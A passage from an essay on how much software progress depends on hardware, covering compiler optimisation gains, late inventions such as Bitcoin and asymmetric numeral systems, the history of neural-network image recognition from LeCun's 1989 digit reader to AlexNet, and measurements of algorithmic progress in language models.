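This is one person's judgement about one small task, although it happens to match Kurzweil's estimate. It also fits Brooks's prediction, because doubling every six years gives a little more than a threefold gain in a decade from all causes together.

### What compilers add

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for the machine. An optimising compiler is also designed to make the translated program run faster. For example, if a loop repeats the same calculation a thousand times, the compiler can make the program do it once and keep the answer.

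In 1998 Todd Proebsting proposed a joke version of Moore's law, in which advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimisation makes a typical program about four times faster and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years. Two doublings in 36 years come to about 4 percent a year.

Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* (2001) tested this by running standard programs with optimisation switched off and comparing the results with the manufacturer's best scores for nearly the same machine. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains amount to just under 3 and just under 5 percent a year. Scott put the yearly gain from hardware at 60 percent.

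Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, called this kind of comparison wrong because "unoptimised" has no objective meaning. Scott acknowledged that his compiler made some improvements even with optimisation off. Lopes and Regehr suspected that 4 percent a year was too high. A better test compiles the same program with an old and a new compiler and runs both versions on the same machine.

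Three such tests exist for recent compilers. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) compared two versions of GCC, a widely used free compiler, on a neural network program. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared two versions of GCC's rival LLVM on a library for processing 3D models. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (da Silva, Leite and Pereira, 2025) compared several versions of GCC on an artificial program.

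| Compilers | Period | Gain in speed | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GCC 4.1.1 to 4.9.1 | 2006 to 2014 | 4% | about 140 years |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 2010 to 2020 | 10–20% | 40 to 75 years |
| GCC 5 to 14 | nine years | 37% | about 20 years |

The results vary too much to put much weight on any single doubling time. Each comes from one program or library, and programmers had already tuned the 3D library by hand, which left less for the compiler to improve. The gains in all the tests were far smaller than the growth in hardware speed.

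Even these small gains partly depended on hardware. With full optimisation, LLVM 11 took about twice as long to compile the library as LLVM 2.7 did, and GCC 14 took about 42 percent longer than GCC 5. Programmers would have been less willing to wait on older computers. *Collective Mind* also improved the old compiler without new ideas, using only extra compute during development. It tested at least 100 combinations of settings for the 2006 version of GCC, and the best one improved the program's running time by 27 percent, much more than eight years of compiler development had achieved.

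Tests on a fixed program do understate the value of optimisation, because optimisation also lets people write in a style that would otherwise be too slow. da Silva and colleagues compiled a program written in V, a young language, in two ways. V's own compiler, which does little optimisation, produced code that took about 3,200 seconds to run. Translating the program into C and using an optimising compiler cut the time to 270 seconds. For some programmers, that 12-fold difference determines whether V is fast enough to use.

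### Abstraction as a gain

Abstraction hides details. A programmer can use a library to sort a list without knowing how it does so, and programmers in Java or C# rarely have to decide when to release memory. Abstraction saves labour and lets people write larger programs, but it uses more computing power at run time, and in everyday software it has taken up most of the growth in hardware. Larus argues that this was not all waste, because nobody could write today's software with the handcraft methods used on machines with 4 kilobytes of memory.

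Computer memory once limited the size of software teams. *Memory capacity growth*, a blog post, describes a time when customers' computers had 64 kilobytes of memory and one or two very capable developers could write a saleable program in a year. A company had no reason to hire a large team, because the program it wrote would not have fitted on a typical customer's machine. As memory grew, large teams became useful and then necessary.

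Programs have kept growing since. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2017), in *The long-term growth rate of evolving software*, analysed over 404 million lines of code and found that the code in a system doubles about every 42 months. That is a sevenfold increase in a decade, while hardware that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Larus had also found that hardware grew faster than the code in Windows.

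In a cross test of old and new software on old and new machines, abstraction makes new everyday software worse than the old software on an old machine, if it runs at all. The old software is extremely fast on a new machine, but it can't edit video or check grammar as the user types. Almost all the gain comes from combining new software with new hardware, so it is hardware-enabled in the strictest sense, unlike much of the progress in solvers.

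The underlying ideas, like the depth buffer, are older than their widespread use. John McCarthy's language Lisp had automatic memory management around 1960, but the technique became common in business software only after Java appeared in 1995. Wirth complained that the central idea of object-oriented programming, tying data to the operations allowed on it, had returned under a new name after 25 years.

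Some of the computing power is still wasted, however, partly for economic reasons. Suppose 100 hours of tuning would save each user of a program one second a day. A million users would together save about 278 hours a day, more than the tuning took. But the company would pay for the tuning, while the time saved would go to its users. If customers choose programs by their features, the company will spend the 100 hours on another feature.

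Larus expected this to change after about 2004, when processors gained more cores but each core improved much more slowly. He thought companies might have to remove old features from a program that can use only one core, or make those features more efficient, before they could add new ones. If most software gains depend on better hardware, this is what we would expect when hardware stops improving. He thought services that run on large groups of servers could avoid this constraint, because each user's request can have its own core.

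### Did any important invention come late?

So far, everyday software supports the claim. The participant in the 2010 discussion who imagined giving modern computers to the people of 1970 also proposed a way to look for counterexamples, by sorting inventions according to when they appeared:

- **Ideas that waited for hardware.** People developed them while the necessary computers were too expensive or did not exist, as Turing did with his chess program.
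- **Ideas that arrived with the hardware.** People thought of them soon after suitable computers became cheap, which suggests that they mainly needed a reason to try.
- **Ideas that came late.** Suitable computers had been cheap for a long time before anyone thought of them.

The participant could not name any software idea that came later than hardware allowed. If there are none, hardware has determined when every important kind of software appeared.

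Spreadsheets and web browsers both appeared soon after the hardware they needed. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979 for the Apple II, which was released in 1977. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990, and Mosaic made browsers popular in 1993, as the internet was opening up to the public. The basic ideas were older. People used spreadsheet-like programs on large computers in the 1960s, and Douglas Engelbart demonstrated linked documents and a mouse in 1968, using a large computer. If we define the browser broadly enough, the idea existed before the hardware that made it practical.

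Others in the discussion suggested binary search, which finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of it. According to Donald Knuth, the method appeared in print in 1946, but the first version without mistakes didn't appear until 1962. The idea was as old as computers, and the delay had little to do with their speed. The delay shows how hard it is to get even simple programs right.

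Four later inventions are more serious candidates. The hardware dates are rough estimates.

| Invention | First appeared | Hardware sufficient | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1970–1977 | about 1960 on a large computer, 1980s at home | the idea, a suitable mathematical function |
| BitTorrent | 2001 | about 1990 | fast home connections, users with large files |
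| Bitcoin | 2008 | middle to late 1990s | a way to reward strangers for keeping records |
| Asymmetric numeral systems | about 2007 | 1980s | the idea |

**Public-key cryptography** lets two people who have never met communicate secretly while others listen. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published one method in 1976. The two people openly agree on a prime number *p* and another number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*<sup>*a*</sup> after division by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder of *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, they send each other 4 and 10, and both end up with 18. If the prime is long enough, an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer has no practical way to find the shared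 number.

With a 150-digit prime, computing each power takes about 750 multiplications of very long numbers, or roughly 340,000 ordinary multiplications on a computer that handles 36 bits at a time. A large computer of the early 1960s could do at least 10,000 of these a second, so it would have needed about half a minute. The mathematics was much older. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the general idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a working method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997.

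Public-key cryptography came about ten years late for governments, which could afford large computers and spent a lot of effort delivering secret keys. It came early for everyone else, because home computers were not fast enough for it until the 1980s. It therefore fails the strict test, which requires the hardware to have been cheap, but it does show that people can discover an important method without much development compute.

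**BitTorrent**, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, distributes large files without a large server. It cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece also passes it on to others. To give a 700-megabyte file to 1,000 people, an ordinary server has to send 700 gigabytes. With BitTorrent, the original owner may have to send little more than one full copy.

A personal computer of 1990 could have split files and checked the pieces, as BitTorrent does. But few people then had a permanent connection, and sending 700 megabytes over a telephone line would have taken days. Fast home connections began to spread in the late 1990s, and the music-sharing service Napster attracted millions of users soon after its launch in 1999. BitTorrent was not a late invention, because it appeared only a few years after the network it needed. Processors were fast enough much earlier, so hardware explains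 the timing only if it includes cables and modems as well as computing power.

**Bitcoin** is a stronger candidate. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in 2008 as electronic money without a bank. Computers on the network keep a shared list of payments. They compete to add the next block of payments by trying numbers until one solves a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The system keeps adjusting the puzzle's difficulty so that someone solves it about every ten minutes.

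Because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to the computers taking part, slower computers would have worked equally well. The system also needs little storage at first. Each block has an 80-byte summary, and a year of summaries takes up about 4 megabytes. The main components already existed. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had published a way to link records in a tamper-evident chain in 1991, and Adam Back had used a similar puzzle against junk email in 1997. A small version could have run on the home computers and telephone connections of the late 1990s.

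Bitcoin therefore arrived about ten years after the hardware it needed became cheap. During that time others, including Wei Dai in 1998, proposed electronic money without a bank, but they did not work out a complete system that strangers would keep running. Nakamoto's design gave strangers a financial reason to keep it running. People still disagree about how useful Bitcoin is, but it clearly created a new kind of software, so it still counts as a late invention.

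**Asymmetric numeral systems**, a compression method that Jarosław Duda developed in the 2000s, holds up even better. Compression programs save space by using fewer bits for common symbols than for rare ones. David Huffman's classic method, published in 1952, gives every symbol a whole number of bits. If a file has only two symbols and one appears 90 percent of the time, the best possible average is 0.47 bits per symbol, but Huffman's method uses a full bit. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, gets close to the best average but usually takes more computation.

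Duda's method stores the message in one growing number *x*. Suppose the program has *M* numbered slots and gives *f* of them, starting at slot *c*, to a particular symbol. To add that symbol to the message, the program calculates

new *x* = *M* × ⌊*x*/*f*⌋ + *c* + (*x* mod *f*)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder after division. With four slots, a common symbol A might get slots 0 to 2 and a rare symbol B slot 3. If *x* is 10, adding A gives 13, while adding B gives 43. The common symbol makes the number grow less, so it takes up less space. To decode 13, the program divides it by 4 and gets a remainder of 1. Slot 1 belongs to A, and reversing the calculation gives back 10.

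A program can compute these steps in advance and store them in a table of a few kilobytes, which would have fitted into a home computer of the 1980s. People already wanted better compression then, because disks were small and modems were slow. Duda did not need a powerful computer to find the method. Nobody had thought of it, so for twenty years or more after the hardware became cheap, programmers chose between the speed of Huffman coding and the better compression of arithmetic coding. Facebook's Zstandard and Apple's LZFSE, two widely used compression programs of the 2010s, both use Duda's idea.

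Asymmetric numeral systems improved an existing kind of software, whereas spreadsheets and browsers gave people something new to do with a computer. If such improvements count, late examples are easy to find, including Gomory's cuts and the PlayStation 3's edge smoothing. Late inventions of entirely new kinds of software are much rarer, and of these four candidates only Bitcoin qualifies.

That rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because we can identify a late invention only after someone makes it. Cheap computers have existed since about 1980, so the longest delay anyone could have observed by 2026 is about 45 years. Today's computers may already be fast enough for important programs that nobody will think of until 2060.

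## Image recognition with neural networks

Neural networks are the usual example of an old software idea that had to wait for faster hardware. Researchers trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, and by 2008 many of them had moved on to other methods. In 2012 a network of the same type won the leading image recognition contest, after a week of training on graphics chips made for computer games.

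### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In image recognition, the first layer takes the pixels as inputs, each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

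A training program sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on an example with a known answer, and measures the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example. Backpropagation finds that direction by working back from the error through the layers.

Two weights are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a network computes *h* = max(0, *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*) and then *y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*, with *x* = 2, *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 3. Then *h* is 1 and *y* is 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1. Working backwards:

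- A tiny increase in *y* raises the error by 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 times as much.
- An increase in *w*<sub>2</sub> raises *y* by *h* = 1 times as much, and so raises the error by 2 times as much.
- An increase in *h* raises *y* by *w*<sub>2</sub> = 3 times as much, and so raises the error by 6 times as much.
- An increase in *w*<sub>1</sub> raises *h* by *x* = 2 times as much, and so raises the error by 12 times as much.

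The program now lowers each weight by, say, a hundredth of its number, which makes *w*<sub>2</sub> 2.98 and *w*<sub>1</sub> 0.38. The output becomes 2.26, and the error falls from 1 to 0.07.

The backward calculation takes about twice as much work as running the network forwards, however many weights there are. The obvious alternative is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network after each change. That would take about 3,000 times as much work for the 1989 network, which had 9,760 weights, and 20 million times as much for the 2012 network, which had 60 million. Backpropagation is therefore a software gain that grows with the size of the network. Paul Werbos and Seppo Linnainmaa had published versions of the calculation in the 1970s, and several groups used it to train networks in the 1980s, so it was decades old by 2012.

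### A digit reader from 1989

Yann LeCun and his colleagues built the 1989 network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It was a convolutional network, in which each unit in the early layers covers only a small patch of the picture and the program applies the same weights at every position. A detector for a vertical stroke then works anywhere in the picture, and the network needs far fewer weights. Training on 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels took three days on a Sun workstation.

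In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network from the published description and trained it on a MacBook Air laptop. Training took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the original. He could not reproduce the original exactly because its pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank pictures from a later collection, and he had to guess some details of the design.

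He then kept the network's size and the training pictures the same and added modern methods one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the pictures | Digits misread |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1989 methods | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing between labels | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the pictures by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
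| Dropout and a simpler function in each unit | 80 | 32 |

Chance alone could easily change a count of 82 by about nine, so the first two changes are hard to judge. The total drop of about 60 percent is much too large to be due to chance. Combining this drop with the training times gives a cross test. The training times for the modern methods are estimates based on the extra passes.

| | Error rate | Time on 1989 workstation | Time on 2022 laptop |
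|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1989 methods | 4.1% | 3 days | 90 seconds |
| Modern methods | 1.6% | almost 12 days | about 5 minutes |

The laptop produced the same errors sooner, and Karpathy found that training the old version for longer hardly helped. The whole improvement in accuracy came from software, and LeCun could have had it in 1989 by waiting nine more days. On this task, as with Gomory's cuts, the evidence goes against the claim. The improvement also can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because the 1989 methods might never reach 1.6 percent error on those pictures, however much compute they had.

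More data also lowered the error rate. With 50,000 training pictures instead of 7,291, the 1989 methods reached 2.7 percent and the modern methods reached 1.25 percent. This improvement depended more on hardware, because Karpathy's run of the old methods made 100 passes through the larger set. That was about 30 times as much training as the original and would have taken the workstation three months.

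Like other cross tests, this one leaves out development compute. Karpathy could try an idea and see the result within minutes, while LeCun would have waited days. Karpathy also knew which ideas were likely to work, because others had spent three decades testing them, mostly on faster machines than LeCun's.

Karpathy's experiment kept the size of the network fixed, so it left out another part of the gain. He tried a miniature version of the vision transformer, a 2020 design, with about the same number of weights and the same compute, and it did worse than the convolutional network. Other inventions, such as connections that let signals skip layers, matter mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

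### What was new in AlexNet

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a single network was wrong 18.2 percent of the time, and that averaging the predictions of seven networks reduced the error rate to 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

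Most of the parts had existed for years.

| Part of AlexNet | Age in 2012 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | decades | trained all eight layers |
| Convolutional layers | over 20 years | removing a middle one cost about 2 percentage points of first-guess accuracy |
| Shifted and mirrored training pictures | about 10 years | allowed a much larger network |
| Rectified linear units | 2 years | sixfold faster training in a smaller test |
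| Dropout | a few months | less memorising of the training pictures, for about twice as much training |
| Competition between neighbouring detectors | new variant | 1.2 points fewer errors |
| One network spread over two graphics chips | new | 1.2 points fewer errors |

The scale of the training was also new. It took five to six days on two graphics cards that had cost about $500 each. A convolution repeats the same small calculation at every position in a picture, which suits a chip designed to do the same for every pixel of a game. Sara Hooker later called this kind of lucky match the "hardware lottery". Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of the network, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had to write their own fast code for convolution.

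Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that training it took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about seven million times what LeCun's network needed. At the speed of LeCun's training run, the Sun workstation would have taken about 60,000 years.

### Was hardware all that was missing?

Several of the researchers involved have given hardware much of the credit. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called the history of neural networks inseparable from hardware and pointed out that the perceptron, an early network, stored its weights in resistors turned by motors. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group trained convolutional networks on graphics chips (GPUs) before AlexNet, titled one section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" The AlexNet team expected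 further improvement "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

AlexNet's timing supports the view that hardware enabled the gain. The graphics cards it needed and the contest that supplied its training data both dated from 2010, and AlexNet appeared within two years of them.

But the data was a separate requirement. In the epilogue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same three researchers called the labelled photographs, not the chips, "the essential missing ingredient". The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Fei-Fei Li's team was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built the collection, and Li persisted despite a lot of scepticism. Cheap disks and the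 web made ImageNet possible, since even the contest's 1.2 million pictures take up over 200 gigabytes uncompressed at the size AlexNet used. But Li's decision to build it and the labelling work did not follow from faster processors.

Training methods had also been a problem. In his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton said that networks with many layers had fallen out of favour because labelled data was scarce and good weights were hard to find.

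The second difficulty is that backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's function as the signal passes back through the layers. With the older S-shaped function tanh, the slope is 1 at the centre but only about 0.01 when a unit's total input is 3. After a few layers of units with inputs that large, almost nothing is left of the signal, and the early layers stop learning. The starting weights therefore have to keep the total inputs in a middle range.

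Rectified linear units use the function max(0, *x*), whose slope is 1 for any positive input. In a test on a four-layer network, they reached a given training error six times faster than tanh did. If the same held for AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about a month instead of a week. If hardware speed doubled every two years, a sixfold gain would have taken about five years.

The function is so simple that a programmer in 1989 could have added it in a minute, but it might not have seemed worth keeping. When Karpathy made only this change to the 1989 network, he saw no substantial improvement. One of the two tests measured final accuracy and the other measured training speed, but together they suggest that the new function mainly helps larger networks. If so, the gain is partly hardware-enabled, because researchers with small networks had little reason to look for the function.

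Dropout is stronger evidence that ideas were missing. It switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. This discourages the network from memorising its training examples (regularisation), which AlexNet did too much without dropout. Karpathy also credited dropout with most of the last improvement in his small network, so it would have been useful in 1989.

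Before 2012, Hinton recommended finding good weights by first training the layers on unlabelled pictures, then using the result as the starting point for ordinary training. AlexNet's designers expected this to help but left it out for simplicity and started from small random weights. The network still trained well with enough labelled pictures, a fast chip and the new function. Hinton's workaround became unnecessary, much as cheap memory had made many hidden-surface methods unnecessary in graphics.

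The core of AlexNet was an old method that needed faster hardware, but no one has shown that a larger version of the 1989 recipe would have won the 2012 contest. Karpathy's cross test did not include that combination. The AlexNet team's own experiments suggest that the larger version would have trained slowly and memorised too much of its training data.

### The 44-fold cut in training compute

After 2012 it became possible to measure software gains in image recognition properly, because AlexNet provided a fixed target. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks on ImageNet with mostly standard settings and stopped counting when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed is

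compute per picture × number of pictures × number of passes

and they followed the lowest value over time.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

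GoogLeNet used more compute per pass than AlexNet but needed only 8 passes instead of 90. By 2019, EfficientNet needed only 4 passes, and each used less compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown compared this 44-fold gain with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. The two gains multiply, because the 44-fold figure counts arithmetic operations, and a network needs the same number of operations on a slow chip as on a fast one. If the price of an operation fell 11-fold, the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 × 11, or about 480. Some readers mistakenly concluded that hardware accounts for 11 of the 44, leaving only a fourfold gain for software.

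Training costs can fall even faster than that. In a public competition, the cost of training ResNet-50, a more accurate network, fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That drop reflects better algorithms as well as better chips, cheaper rental and more efficient use of the chips.

The 44-fold gain depends on several choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly the weights change, which often improved the newer networks' results by a factor of two to four. But designers had tuned the newer networks for high final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so more tuning would probably have increased the gain.

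Hernandez and Brown credited the gain mainly to five developments. Designers left out less useful connections, rescaled the signals between layers, let signals skip layers, chose better proportions for each network and used computers to search for designs. The proportions matter because enlarging a network takes more than adding units. Resizing one network to suit AlexNet's target made it 2.1 times more efficient.

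Computer search for network designs is hardware-enabled because a program has to train many candidate networks to find a good one. EfficientNet, which came partly from such a search, needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet. The 44-fold figure includes only the final training run, not the compute used in the search.

More speculatively, Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold and software efficiency grew 25-fold, for an estimated 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Moore's law accounts for only about an eightfold increase over six years, so most of the growth in physical compute came from larger budgets and from using many chips at once. The researchers who found the software gains also had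 rapidly growing amounts of compute, and the 44-fold figure doesn't show how many of those gains they would have found without it.

### Dividing the credit

AlexNet's accuracy is a low target by later standards. Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model of over a hundred published image networks instead, so that they could compare networks at different levels of accuracy. In simplified form,

accuracy ≈ *σ*(*C*) × *σ*(*D*)

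where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *C* stands for effective compute and *D* for effective data. Both grow with the physical quantity and with the year of publication. For compute, the estimate was

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

with compute measured in multiples of AlexNet's. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to *C*, while a doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. One year of research was therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute. After repeating the estimate on many random resamplings of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the compute required halved about every nine months.

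The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.4-fold to 8-fold. The model assumes a constant rate of progress because there was too little data to detect changes in that rate. It uses the year as a proxy for the quality of the algorithms, so any other improvement over time that the compute and data figures miss counts as algorithmic progress.

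Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit among algorithms, compute and data using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all six possible orders of upgrading the three. The average is still a convention, like splitting the interaction evenly in a cross test.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
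| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most in the first years after AlexNet, while compute and data mattered more later. The order was the opposite in chess, where hardware dominated early and software later.

The choice of target matters as much here as it did in chess. Erdil and Besiroglu used their model to estimate that the compute needed to name 60 percent of pictures correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, the estimated halving time was under a month, because early networks would have needed enormous amounts of compute to get that far. This is one reason their general estimate of the halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

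### Language models on a 1998 computer

A hobby project showed how much an old computer can do with a network that someone else has trained. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran small language models, neural networks that write text, on a Windows 98 computer bought second-hand for £118.88. The computer had 128 megabytes of memory and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*, a 350 MHz processor. EXO Labs used a 26-year-old compiler to build the program, an adaptation of 700 lines of C by Karpathy.

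EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* gives the speeds in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Weights in the model | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|
| 260,000 | 39 |
| 15 million | 1.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) |

The smallest model wrote a simple story faster than most people read. The largest did not fit into memory, so EXO Labs estimated its speed from part of the model and the speed of the disk. At that rate, a 100-word answer would take about four hours. Computers only ten years newer do much better. In *Everything I've learned so far about running local LLMs*, Willison (2024) relayed a report that the programmer Chris Wellons had run a 360-million-weight model on a laptop from about 2008.

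Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because training adds a backward calculation. If 100 million tokens of children's stories are enough to train the two smaller models, the Windows 98 machine would need about three months for the smallest and nine years for the next at the measured speeds. Better code might make training several times faster, so a patient researcher in 1998 could perhaps have trained a toy model, if anyone had known the design.

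Training the billion-weight model was impractical on 1998 hardware. Running such a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. Training on a trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a current model of that size, therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A processor that completed 350 million operations a second would have needed over 500,000 years. The fastest supercomputer of 1998, at just over a trillion operations a second, would have needed about 150 years.

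## Language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. Since 2025, researchers have retrained old and new designs side by side to find the source of gains in training efficiency. In one set of experiments, most of the gain appears to come from two changes whose value grows with compute. This supports the claim that hardware enables most software gains more directly than the earlier cases do. Another set suggests that the gains came from better training text. Nobody has tested either explanation at the scale of current models.

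### Loss and compute-equivalent gain

At each position in a text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 1.9 to about 1 in 7. No model can reduce the loss to zero, because human writing isn't fully predictable.

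In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the loss of their models closely followed a simple formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute *C* has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the avoidable part of the loss is about *a*/*C*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *a* and *p* depend on the method.

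Suppose an old method has the constants *a* and *p*, and a new one has *b* and *q*. If the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match the old method at *C*, its compute-equivalent gain is *f*(*C*). Setting the two losses equal gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)<sup>1/*q*</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − *p*/*q*</sup>

If *p* and *q* are equal, the gain is the same at every amount of compute. If *q* is larger, the gain keeps growing as people use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

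### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of software progress in language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A team from Epoch AI and MIT gathered published results for 231 models tested on standard collections of text from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each year multiplies the effective size of a model and its training data by a constant factor. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

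At this rate, software gains from 2014 to 2023 would total 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Software therefore contributed 4.3 orders of magnitude and physical compute about 6. Later papers often date the 22,000-fold figure from 2012, when the data begin.

The team had doubts about the larger number. No comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their formula gave small and large models the same yearly gain, although they thought some recent inventions might do little for small models. It also could not separate better algorithms from better training text. Developers usually introduced new methods and larger models at the same time, so it was hard to tell which had helped.

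Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a further problem with the formula, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Some have better algorithms than others, and laboratories may choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates software progress. If better algorithms let laboratories use less data, the formula overstates it.

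Whitfill did not know which was more likely, but found a hint that the estimate was too high. The exponent that describes the benefit of more data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The rate of progress is estimated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so it would reduce the 22,000-fold total to its ninth root, about 3. That is almost certainly too low, because later experiments found larger gains over shorter periods. Whitfill called the calculation a first pass and noted that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, such as differences in model size. He recommended experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm and the compute themselves.

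### What the improvements are worth in small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The figures here come from the 2026 revision.

The comparison is between two designs. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, processes a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. During training it can process every token of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips.

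The first experiments took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---:|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of a simpler rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
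| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling the signals | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the weight changes | under 1.05 |

These gains did not multiply. From the separate tests, Gundlach and colleagues expected that undoing four of the changes together would make the Transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but the measured factor was 1.33. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7-fold. In terms of the cross test, the interaction between the improvements was well below 1. A likely reason is that each part of a modern network works best with the other modern parts, so removing one now reduces efficiency by more than introducing it originally raised it.

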